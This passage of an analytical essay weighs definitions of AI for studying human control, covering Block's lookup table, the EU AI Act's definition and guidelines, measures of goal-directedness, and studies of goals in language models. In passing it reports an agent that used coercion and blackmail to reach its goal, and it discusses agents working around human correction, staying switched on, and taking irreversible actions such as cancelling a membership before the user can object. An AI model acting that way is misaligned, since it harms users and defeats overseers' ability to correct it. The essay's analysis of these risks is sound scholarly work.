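In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses an imagined lookup table for conversation to argue that no behavioural test is enough to establish intelligence. He first revises the Turing test, because its judge is unreliable. A simple program might fool the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and answering with stock phrases, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A judge might also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style was machine-like. Block therefore drops the judge and considers defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

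He then describes a machine that meets it. A large team of programmers lists every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. They might base that party's remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine replies sensibly to everything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

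Nobody could build this machine. If the person typing chose from only a thousand possible remarks at each of thirty turns, the list would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations. By common estimates, the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needs the list only to be finite, because a merely possible counterexample is enough for his purpose.

One objection is that every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have their own even though they owe it largely to their parents. His machine has only a store of other people's answers. Another objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves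 against the other. People who find this out stop thinking he is a genius, without changing what they mean by "genius".

That answer also helps explain what is right about the AI effect. Learning how a machine works can be a good reason to stop calling the machine intelligent, but only if its method turns out to be something like copying. People affected by the AI effect stop using the word for nearly any method they understand.

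*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his conclusion doesn't follow, because the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example refutes one behavioural definition but not all of them. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends such tests, but calls the possibility Block raises, that a machine has merely memorised its answers, the best argument against them.

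Block's argument gives only limited support to definitions of AI by technique. He holds that at least one way of producing behaviour isn't intelligent, but he leaves open how many ways are. In his view, Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent. So it doesn't follow from his argument that AI has to involve machine learning, neural networks or any other particular technique.

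Intelligence also may not be the right thing to test for when analysing control. If Block's machine were connected to a missile launcher, it would give the same orders as an intelligent machine with the same conversational habits and be just as dangerous, so an analysis of control over outcomes should include it. Its inner workings do matter for control over the machine itself. Its programmers could delete one bad reply without disturbing the rest, as the clerk could with the loan table. In Block's second version, the machine stores exactly one reply to each remark, so they could also look up in advance what it would say. But these advantages are largely theoretical, since the list is far too long for anybody to check.

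### The European Union's definition

The European Union has made the fullest official attempt to separate AI from ordinary software. Most of its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies only to "AI systems", so companies need to know which of their programs qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give its official interpretation of the definition in Article 3(1) of the Act. The first version dates from February 2025 and the final version from July.

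Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some level of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence physical or virtual environments.

Nearly all of this wording comes from the OECD, whose definition Chin and colleagues also chose. The OECD's first version, from 2019, referred to human-defined objectives. Its 2023 revision replaced these with "explicit or implicit objectives", so a machine that picks up an objective from its training data can still be AI. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems differ. The EU's legislators moved both into the definition itself, which is probably why it contains the odd condition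 that a system "may" adapt, a condition every system meets.

The European Commission divides the definition into seven elements. The manager's hand-written loan rule is a useful test of how much each element excludes.

| Element | The Commission's reading | Does the hand-written loan rule meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Yes |
| Autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Probably, since it turns typed answers into a decision by itself |
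| Adaptiveness | Optional | It doesn't have to |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Probably, such as lending to people who will repay |
| Inference | Indispensable | No, because a person wrote the rule |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes |
| Influence on surroundings | Physical or virtual | Yes |

Inference is the only element that clearly excludes the rule, and the Commission calls it the "key, indispensable condition" that distinguishes AI systems from others. The Commission relies on recital 12, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, which excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

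The Commission holds that a system can infer both during use, by producing outputs from inputs, and during development, by deriving a model from data. It takes the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to development. Because an element of the definition needn't be present in both phases, a spam filter that learned from labeled emails and then stopped learning is still an AI system.

Two kinds of technique are supposed to make inference possible, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The second kind includes expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. One of the Commission's main examples is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, but people wrote its rules, so it seems to infer only when it is used. The Commission adds that its notion of inference is compatible with an international standard that defines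 inference as deriving conclusions from known premises, and by that standard the tax calculator infers too.

Having made the condition this wide, the Commission lists four classes of system that may infer "in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition:

- systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as databases, standard spreadsheets and sales dashboards
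- classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for finding good approximate solutions, such as those in a traditional chess program
- simple prediction systems, such as one that uses last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's

The Commission excludes these systems because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". That capacity sounds much like adaptiveness, which it has just said is optional. The Commission may mean something else by adjusting an output, but it doesn't explain what.

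### The chess program

The Commission's chess program uses minimax, a method for choosing a move by assuming that the opponent will answer as well as possible. Suppose the opponent's possible replies to move A lead to positions that the program scores at +3 and −5, and the replies to move B lead to positions scored at +1 and 0. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the lower score in each case, so it compares −5 with 0 and plays B. Real chess programs look many moves ahead in this way and use a formula to score the positions they reach.

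The Commission excludes a program that uses minimax from its definition because the program applies predefined rules and doesn't need to learn from data. The same is true of the medical expert system, which the Commission includes. The list of included techniques also contains "search and optimisation methods", and minimax is a standard example of a search method.

It is hard to find a distinction that would count expert systems as AI but exclude minimax chess programs. An expert system can combine its rules in ways that no specialist worked out beforehand, but a minimax program also reaches positions that no programmer considered. Nor can chess be excluded because it is only a game, since the Act contains no exception for games and would presumably cover a chess program that learns from experience. The law firm blog Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission means to exclude basic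 rules and include complex ones, whoever wrote them. That would explain why the spreadsheet is excluded, but hardly why the chess program is, since the blog itself calls it highly complex.

A single program can also cross the boundary as it changes. The chess engine Stockfish used hand-written scoring until 2020, when its programmers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Under the Commission's interpretation, Stockfish probably became an AI system that year. Its search method stayed much the same, and it was just as easy to switch off. For control, the main difference is that people could no longer directly see why it rated a position highly.

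Similar conflicts appear elsewhere in the guidelines. The Commission lists "sorting, searching, matching, chaining" among the ways an AI system can reason, but excludes databases that sort and filter. It also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without saying how they differ from the medical expert systems it counts as AI. Its definition excludes a machine-learning system that predicts traffic on a satellite network to help allocate power and bandwidth, but includes one that predicts energy consumption from smart meters. The Commission explains that the satellite system only improves computational performance, though deciding which region gets bandwidth looks like an ordinary decision that affects people.

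### Regression and simple predictors

The engineer's loan model raises the most practical version of the problem. The Commission names linear and logistic regression as traditional methods, and places systems that improve or approximate them outside the definition. Lawyers have read this exclusion in opposite ways. According to Data Protection Report, it could take regression itself out of scope, which would greatly affect lenders and insurers. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' statement *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that regression is excluded only where it serves to improve mathematical optimisation. On that reading, a regression model used to decide who gets a public benefit would be an AI system.

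The ICCL's reading fits the rest of the text better, because the Commission contrasts adjustments that make a computation run faster with adjustments to a decision-making model, and the engineer's weights belong to a decision-making model. However, *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) reports that companies and regulators are still unsure whether logistic regression is AI under the Act. In practice, lenders also often use partly automated procedures to sort figures such as income into bands before running the regression. In the loan example, somebody had to decide how many months in a job make it "steady". If a program chose that cut-off from the data, there is a stronger case that the system infers, even though the regression is the same.

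As part of its argument about optimisation, the Commission says that long use can indicate that a system does not go beyond basic data processing. The ICCL calls this reasoning bizarre, and it does seem indefensible as a test of what a system is. It could classify two identical programs differently if one dated from 1990 and the other was written independently last week. The reasoning gives official form to the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes familiar. On this basis, today's language models would start to look like basic data processing after enough years of use.

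The Commission's exclusion of simple prediction systems depends on results, whereas the test for inference depends on technique. It covers all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission excludes such a system "due to its performance", even if it technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this would exclude a neural network that predicts the temperature no better than last week's average does. The network would not count as AI because it performs badly, which is the problem Schuett raised with requiring AI to achieve its goals. The Commission's own examples are all harmless averages, so it probably meant to exclude only methods that are simple in themselves. Referring to the method instead of the performance would have made this clear.

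The ICCL also finds a contradiction between the guidelines and the Act. In recital 12, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission says that some optimisation systems have the capacity to infer but do not transcend basic data processing, which is impossible if the recital is right.

### What can be said for the Commission

Some of these faults began with the legislators. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined only by people, but includes approaches that infer from knowledge people have encoded. Data Protection Report points out that these passages already look contradictory. The Commission could not delete either passage, so it had to interpret both.

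The EU AI Act's definition of AI also had to be narrow enough to keep the law workable, since a definition that included every program that derives outputs from inputs would have covered most of the software in Europe. But programs range continuously from those that compute an average to large neural networks, so any boundary will separate some systems that are nearly alike. The European Commission partly acknowledges this. It warns against applying the definition mechanically, says that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible, and notes that its guidelines are not binding.

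Long use is a sensible reason to regulate a system less, but not a reason to classify it as something other than AI. Data Protection Report suggests that the Act is aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. After decades of using regression, lenders know a good deal about how it fails, which makes it easier to predict and correct. But long use can also make control harder if an institution has forgotten how to work without the system.

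These replies are a better defense of a rough boundary than of an inconsistent one. The Commission could have said that it was excluding certain AI techniques because their risks were low. Instead, it presented the exclusions as an account of what inference is, and no general principle fits all of its examples.

### A loose definition with filters behind it

The definition was still in force at the end of 2026. The EU amended the Act that July, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, repeat the definition and refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for its meaning.

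Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act. Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) discusses two early cases, but both concern Article 86, and Smith thought neither could yet succeed on that basis. One is about whether a customer may know how a telephone company automatically generated its bills. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes a question closer to the boundary of AI. A Bulgarian court has asked whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data an expert has entered.

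The law can work with an uncertain definition because being an AI system has few consequences by itself. The Act bans some practices, requires transparency for some systems and places heavier duties on "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or because its purpose is on a list that includes judging a person's creditworthiness. Even then, it may be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, although systems that profile people cannot be exempted this way. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so including a spam filter in the definition does little harm.

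The filters apply only to systems that meet the definition, though, so they can exempt a harmless system that it included but can't bring in a harmful one that it left out. The engineer's loan model assesses creditworthiness, so if it is an AI system, it will almost certainly be high-risk, and the bank will have duties that are due to apply from December 2027. If regression is not AI, the bank has none of those duties. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, finds that the difficulty for financial companies is often in deciding which of their programs are AI systems, before they classify the risk.

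A philosopher who borrows Article 3(1) gets the wide definition without the filters that narrow it. A claim such as "people cannot reliably correct AI" would then be false, because the definition includes spam filters, which people can correct. The philosopher could discuss only AI systems that can act without step-by-step approval. But that condition, rather than the definition, would then mostly determine the subject, much as in Schuett's proposal to name the source of the risk, and it would need its own defence. Adding conditions would also not bring back anything the definition excludes, such as the manager's hand-written rule. That is a serious loss for an author concerned with control over outcomes, because the rule produces exactly the same refusals as the engineer's model.

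## Using goal-directedness to set the boundary

If an employee stops any of the bank's three loan programs from refusing an applicant, the program does nothing about it, and the EU's definition ignores this shared trait. An AI agent assigned to keep loan losses low might look for another way to keep the applicant out, such as demanding a document that few people have. Some writers would therefore limit an analysis of control to systems that pursue goals, whatever engineers build them from. This boundary treats a hand-written planner and a neural network alike, and it excludes all three loan programs.

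Goal-directedness is an attractive place to set the boundary because a system pursuing a goal may work around obstacles, which can include human correction. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why goals matter for safety. Goal-directed behaviour can go badly wrong in situations the designers did not anticipate, and systems with quite different goals may all benefit from acquiring resources and staying switched on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) turns a similar thought into a formal argument that, for a wide range of goals, a human override usually leaves a system further from its goal. The main property this argument requires of the agent is goal-directedness, although the calculation also rests on four further assumptions.

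A goal can also lead a system to use means that nobody wanted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses an agent that identified its goal correctly and then resorted to coercion and blackmail to reach it. The agent was competent, so a competence test would have missed the problem.

An author who adopts this boundary still has to explain when a machine has a goal, without assuming that goals make machines dangerous.

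### The intentional stance and the thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and what they know about how the thing is built. From the design stance, they rely on what it was designed to do, as when they predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, they treat the thing "as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). They work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

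Dennett held that people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. An author who accepts this doesn't have to find out whether machines really want anything. Someone playing against a chess program does best to assume that it wants to win, and the assumption works equally well if the program has no inner life.

The intentional stance is hard to use as a boundary because it works on almost anything. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20°C, believing that it is at 18°C and turning on the heater for that reason. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case because describing it as a mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") is about as simple as describing it by its goal ("keep the temperature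 near the setting"). A falling stone is easier to classify. Newton's laws predict its parabolic path directly, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola to be explained.

The neural network that suggested moves for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is at the other extreme. It can play well without looking ahead, so in a sense it only reacts to the board. But a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so it is much shorter to describe it as wanting to win at Go.

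This example also shows a weakness in Dennett's criterion. The goal-based description is useful partly because nobody can follow the numbers. If engineers learned to read them easily, the description would help them less in predicting what the network does, even though the network would play as before. A definition based on usefulness can therefore depend on what people currently understand, as the definitions based on opacity did.

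*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recommends studying thermostats even though some philosophers deny that they are true agents. Those philosophers may be right, but a thermostat can still behave as if it were an agent. An analysis of control can reasonably leave that dispute open, since a missile that behaves as if it wanted to hit a city does as much damage as one that really wants to. A thermostat can also work around some obstacles. It keeps the heater on for longer if someone opens a window, but it has no other way to warm the room if someone unplugs the heater. An inbox agent that cannot delete a message might archive it, block the sender or ask a colleague's agent to delete it. The number of alternatives open to a system matters more for control than whether it has a goal in the most minimal sense.

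### Weighing a goal against a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues replace "useful for prediction" with a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which acts to achieve something. An observer works out how probable the system's behaviour is under each description and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

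odds of agent to device = prior odds × (probability of the behaviour if agent ÷ probability of the behaviour if device)

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a large square room with a balloon in each corner. At each step it can move one tile up, down, left or right. It makes ten moves, some up and some right, without yet reaching the same row or column as a balloon.

If the robot is a device that moves at random, each move has probability 1/4, so this exact sequence has probability (1/4)^10 = 2^(−20). Now suppose it is an agent, that each balloon is equally likely to be its goal, and that it chooses at random among the moves that bring it closer to that goal. Only the top-right balloon fits all ten moves, and it had a 1/4 chance of being the goal. Moving up and moving right both bring the robot closer to that balloon, so each move has probability 1/2. The sequence therefore has probability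 1/4 × (1/2)^10 = 2^(−12).

Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions equal prior probability, which makes the prior odds 1. The result is

2^(−12) ÷ 2^(−20) = 2^8 = 256

so the odds are 256 to 1 that the robot is an agent, a probability of about 99.6%.

The prior and the choice of mechanical explanation are both open to challenge. An observer who believed beforehand that only one such robot in a thousand had a goal would start from odds of 1 to 999 and end at 256 to 999, or a probability of about 20%. The choice of mechanical explanation matters even more. Random movement in all four directions explains the sequence poorly. If the device instead picks two of the four directions at the start and then chooses randomly between them at each step, the sequence has probability 1/6 × (1/2)^10, because there are six possible pairs. Equal priors then give odds of only 1.5 to 1 in favour of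 a goal, so the same behaviour is now only weak evidence for one.

Orseau and colleagues ran a similar but richer test on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices responded to whatever was in front of them and to their own last move. When the system ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation strongly favoured a device, although someone might have said the wall-follower wanted to avoid walls. A direct route to one balloon favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. So did a clumsy route that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because a system without a goal was unlikely to take even that route.

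In another run, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked more like a device than an agent until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals, after which the agent explanation was much more probable. They accept that this probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. That dependence is tolerable for work on the control problem if observers state their assumptions, but two authors can't use "more than 50% likely to be an agent" as a common boundary unless they also agree on which rival explanations to consider.

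### What the system would do in a different world

Kenton and colleagues point out that a method based only on actual behaviour could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the perfect size to block a pipe, because it would be very effective at reducing the flow of water. They also object that in simple settings, such as a single choice between two options, a goal can hardly make the description of the behaviour any shorter.

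By their own definition, an agent is a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. To test the robot, someone could rewire it so that the command "up" moved it down, and give it a chance to learn this. A robot heading for a balloon would then change its commands, while one that picked between two commands at random would not.

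Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on three icy squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but 25% of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choice depended on what the choice would achieve. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

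This test fits the control problem well because only a system that can adapt to a correction can work around it. A correction changes how a system's actions affect the world, for instance when an administrator removes an agent's permission to delete files. A system that can adapt to the change may still choose not to, so the definition leaves open whether people can control agents.

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what the observer includes in the system. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. After training, the learned policy is usually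 frozen and would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects, so only the policy together with its training process counts as an agent.

Neither choice gives a satisfactory boundary. If training doesn't count, Wiener's missile machine, trained on war games and then frozen, is not an agent. But if it does count, a system using the manager's hand-written loan rule is also an agent, since the manager would have written a different rule if loans had worked differently. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems to explain where the goals come from, but it gives an author little help in judging what the finished machine could do to avoid a correction.

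This difficulty is less pressing than it was in 2022, because agents built on language models can respond to an error message by trying another method, without retraining.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who both worked on it, later joined two colleagues in developing a measure with degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that goals are justified by the predictions they make possible. To calculate the score, an observer

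- picks the system's decisions and a candidate goal
- works out, for every level of success at that goal, the most random behaviour that would achieve it
- finds which of these predicts the system's actual behaviour best
- subtracts how well pure chance would have predicted it.

The middle steps allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. Using the most random behaviour at each level of success avoids assuming the system has habits that the goal doesn't explain.

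A mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's actual choice is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting at chance gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally far from chance.

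MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated walker that had to reach a square beside a cliff while the wind blew it off course. The score fell towards zero as they made the walker's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, even though the walker still behaved perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the walker is aiming at it. The score stayed high when they used the method to search for the goal instead of specifying one, because the walker always went to the nearest target squares and the method identified reaching those squares as its narrower goal.

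A system can score high without being powerful or hard to stop, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. A thermostat that chose between on and off once a minute could score up to 1,440 × 0.69, or about 998, in a day. A chess program with thirty legal moves at each of forty turns could score at most 40 × ln 30, or about 136, in a game. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and it is reasonable to have plenty of evidence that a thermostat regulates temperature. But a cut-off based on the raw score would make a poor definition of AI.

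The result also depends on which goal the observer thinks of. MacDermott and colleagues mention a recommender system that people suspect of trying to influence its users' preferences. If the observer measures only clicks, the score doesn't show whether the system is trying to do this. But any program whose output is fully determined by its input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly that output. They conclude that scoring a language model on the goal of producing its own text would not be very informative.

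*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, finds related problems in attempts to look for goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### Agency and the observer's frame

All three methods require the observer to make choices before calculating anything. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They divide agency into four parts and claim that each depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

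The observer first has to decide what counts as the system, which might be the thermostat alone or the thermostat with its heater. The observer then needs a set of causal variables to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its movement when it flaps its wings, but a wall isn't when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent or find none, depending on which variables the observer chooses.

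The goal itself is the most serious case. A broken thermostat that always produces the same setting could have the goal of producing that setting, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Any behaviour is mathematically optimal for a system that values every outcome equally. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

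Finally, the observer has to decide what counts as adapting. A fixed rule adapts if changing its output with its input is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change. Abel and colleagues call this set of four commitments a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly doubts that anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle, because there are usually many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

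This argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that agency, like mass, exists independently of the observer, but it weakens a working definition much less. Speed is also relative to a frame. A passenger walking along a train moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and perhaps 150 km/h relative to the track. Once a frame is fixed, however, the answer is no longer up to the observer. Police can catch speeding drivers because everyone agrees to measure speed relative to the road.

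Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames. An analysis of control gives more specific guidance. The boundary can go around whatever people would switch off or correct as a unit. The variables should include the correction, and a goal counts if it helps to predict what the system will do afterwards. Adaptation counts if it happens before people could respond to it. In this frame, attributing to a rock the goal of convincing people that it is a rock doesn't help to predict anything. Attributing a goal to the thermostat adds little to what a one-line rule would predict, but attributing one to the inbox agent helps to predict a range of responses that nobody listed in advance. The boundary is still rough, but there is a reason to prefer it to others.

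*The Veto Variable* replies instead that the choice of frame affects which goal an observer attributes to a system but not whether an override leaves the system worse off. This holds only for goals that meet the paper's assumptions. If an observer attributes to the system a goal under which every outcome is equally valuable, an override does not leave it worse off.

### Tools and agents

People who want to avoid the dangers of goal-seeking machines often recommend building tools instead. A user directs a tool at each step, while an agent chooses the steps itself. MacDermott and colleagues cite calls from Dennett and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for deliberately non-agentic AI. If the distinction holds, an author can limit the control problem to agents and treat the safety of tools as an ordinary engineering problem.

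Current usage makes this difficult. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that people may use "agent" for a system that calls tools, one that independently pursues an objective over many steps, or one that changes its behaviour over time. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that always looks up the weather before answering a question about picnics calls a tool, but it isn't an agent by Anthropic's definition because its programmer chose that step.

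Tools can also become parts of agents. A model that only answers questions seems to be a tool, but a short program can repeatedly send it the prompt "What should I do next?", carry out the answer and send back the result. The loop pursues a goal even if neither the model nor the program would alone. Anyone who wants to rely on a model remaining a tool therefore has to control what other people connect to it.

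A stricter account of agency would exclude all of these systems. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), a machine's goal comes from a designer or an observer, while a living thing generates its own most basic goal, which is to stay in existence. That difference may be real, and it matters to biologists, but it is a poor reason to exclude machines from an analysis of control. Wiener's worry was about the purpose that people put into the machine, and an assigned goal can be just as hard to take back as one the machine generated itself.

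Systems that aren't agents can also cause loss of control. The recommender system and the manager's loan rule can both affect outcomes without having goals, so goal-directedness sets a sensible boundary only for someone concerned with control over machines. Even then, it covers systems that might resist correction but leaves out those that people can't correct for other reasons, such as having lost the source code.

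### Profiles instead of a line

Another response is to stop asking whether a system is an agent and describe how far it has the properties of one. Lassiter and Bent use five such dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four, each with levels from 0 to 5:

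- **Autonomy** is how far the system can act without outside direction. At level 2 a person has to stay engaged and ready to take over, and at level 3 the system does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions.
- **Efficacy** is how much the system can change, combined with where it can do so. Simulated surroundings count least and physical ones most, with influence through human intermediaries in between.
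- **Goal complexity** runs from one simple goal to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. At the top level, the system generates goals of its own.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks the system can handle.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a browser. Both models are old now, but the comparison is still useful. It doesn't show how much the tools matter by themselves, because the model changes too. The last column below applies the same levels to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a plain chat window, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not score.

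| | ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chat only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Goal complexity | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Generality | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a user tells a model that her gym has charged her twice and asks it to sort this out. In a chat window, the model can plan the whole dispute, but the only step it can carry out is drafting a letter. She decides whether to send it, and if she closes the window, nothing more happens. With a browser and access to her accounts, the same model can find the second payment, ask for a refund and, if the gym refuses, dispute the charge with the bank and cancel her membership. She may have wanted to keep the membership, but the model could cancel it before she has a chance to object.

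The model's parameters are the same in both cases. The main differences are in its autonomy and efficacy, and these change the control question. In the chat window, she has to judge whether the advice is good. Once the model has tools, she also has to be able to see what it is doing and interrupt it in time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its surroundings and tools.

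Profiles show why a threshold on goal complexity alone is not enough. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy but only 2 for goal complexity, because it pursues the single goal of winning, and only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect nothing except a game of Go. Wiener's missile machine would probably get the same 2 for goal complexity but close to the maximum for efficacy. Requiring a goal complexity of at least 3 would exclude the missile machine despite its high efficacy. A better definition would combine the dimensions, for example by including systems with moderate autonomy and either complex goals or high efficacy.

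Assigning the numbers still requires judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their efficacy levels as rough guidance that needs refinement, and a step from 2 to 3 may not mean as much on one dimension as on another. The top level of autonomy also fails the test of neutrality, because it describes a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control.

### Evidence from language models

In an ordinary conversation, it is hard to tell whether a language model has goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares models with animals, whose basic drives people can usually guess. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, an observer can infer that it believes there is food there. Nobody knows which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. In a chat without tools, its statements are its only actions, so when it contradicts itself, no other behaviour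 shows which statement it "believes". Tools help because an observer can compare what the model writes with what it does to files or a bank account.

An agent may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, even if it is pursuing the goal. To separate ability from goal-directedness, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first used subtasks to estimate what a model could do, then checked how much of that ability it used in a larger task. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that they were measuring a real property of the models.

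Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B find its way across small grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. The model may have acquired a second goal in training, or just a habit of associating keys with progress, and its behaviour doesn't show which.

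Arghal and colleagues therefore also looked inside the model. They trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the positions of the model and its goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions mostly agreed with that map. This is better evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because a rock in a pipe has no map of the pipe. However, the experimenters had chosen the goal and knew how to look for it, and finding a goal that nobody assigned would be much harder.

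*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying preferences that no one assigned to the model. The researchers asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and counting to a billion got a low one. In separate sessions, the models had to pick one of two tasks and do it, and they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated moderately (0.33 to 0.41) with the quality of the work, although another language model judged the quality.

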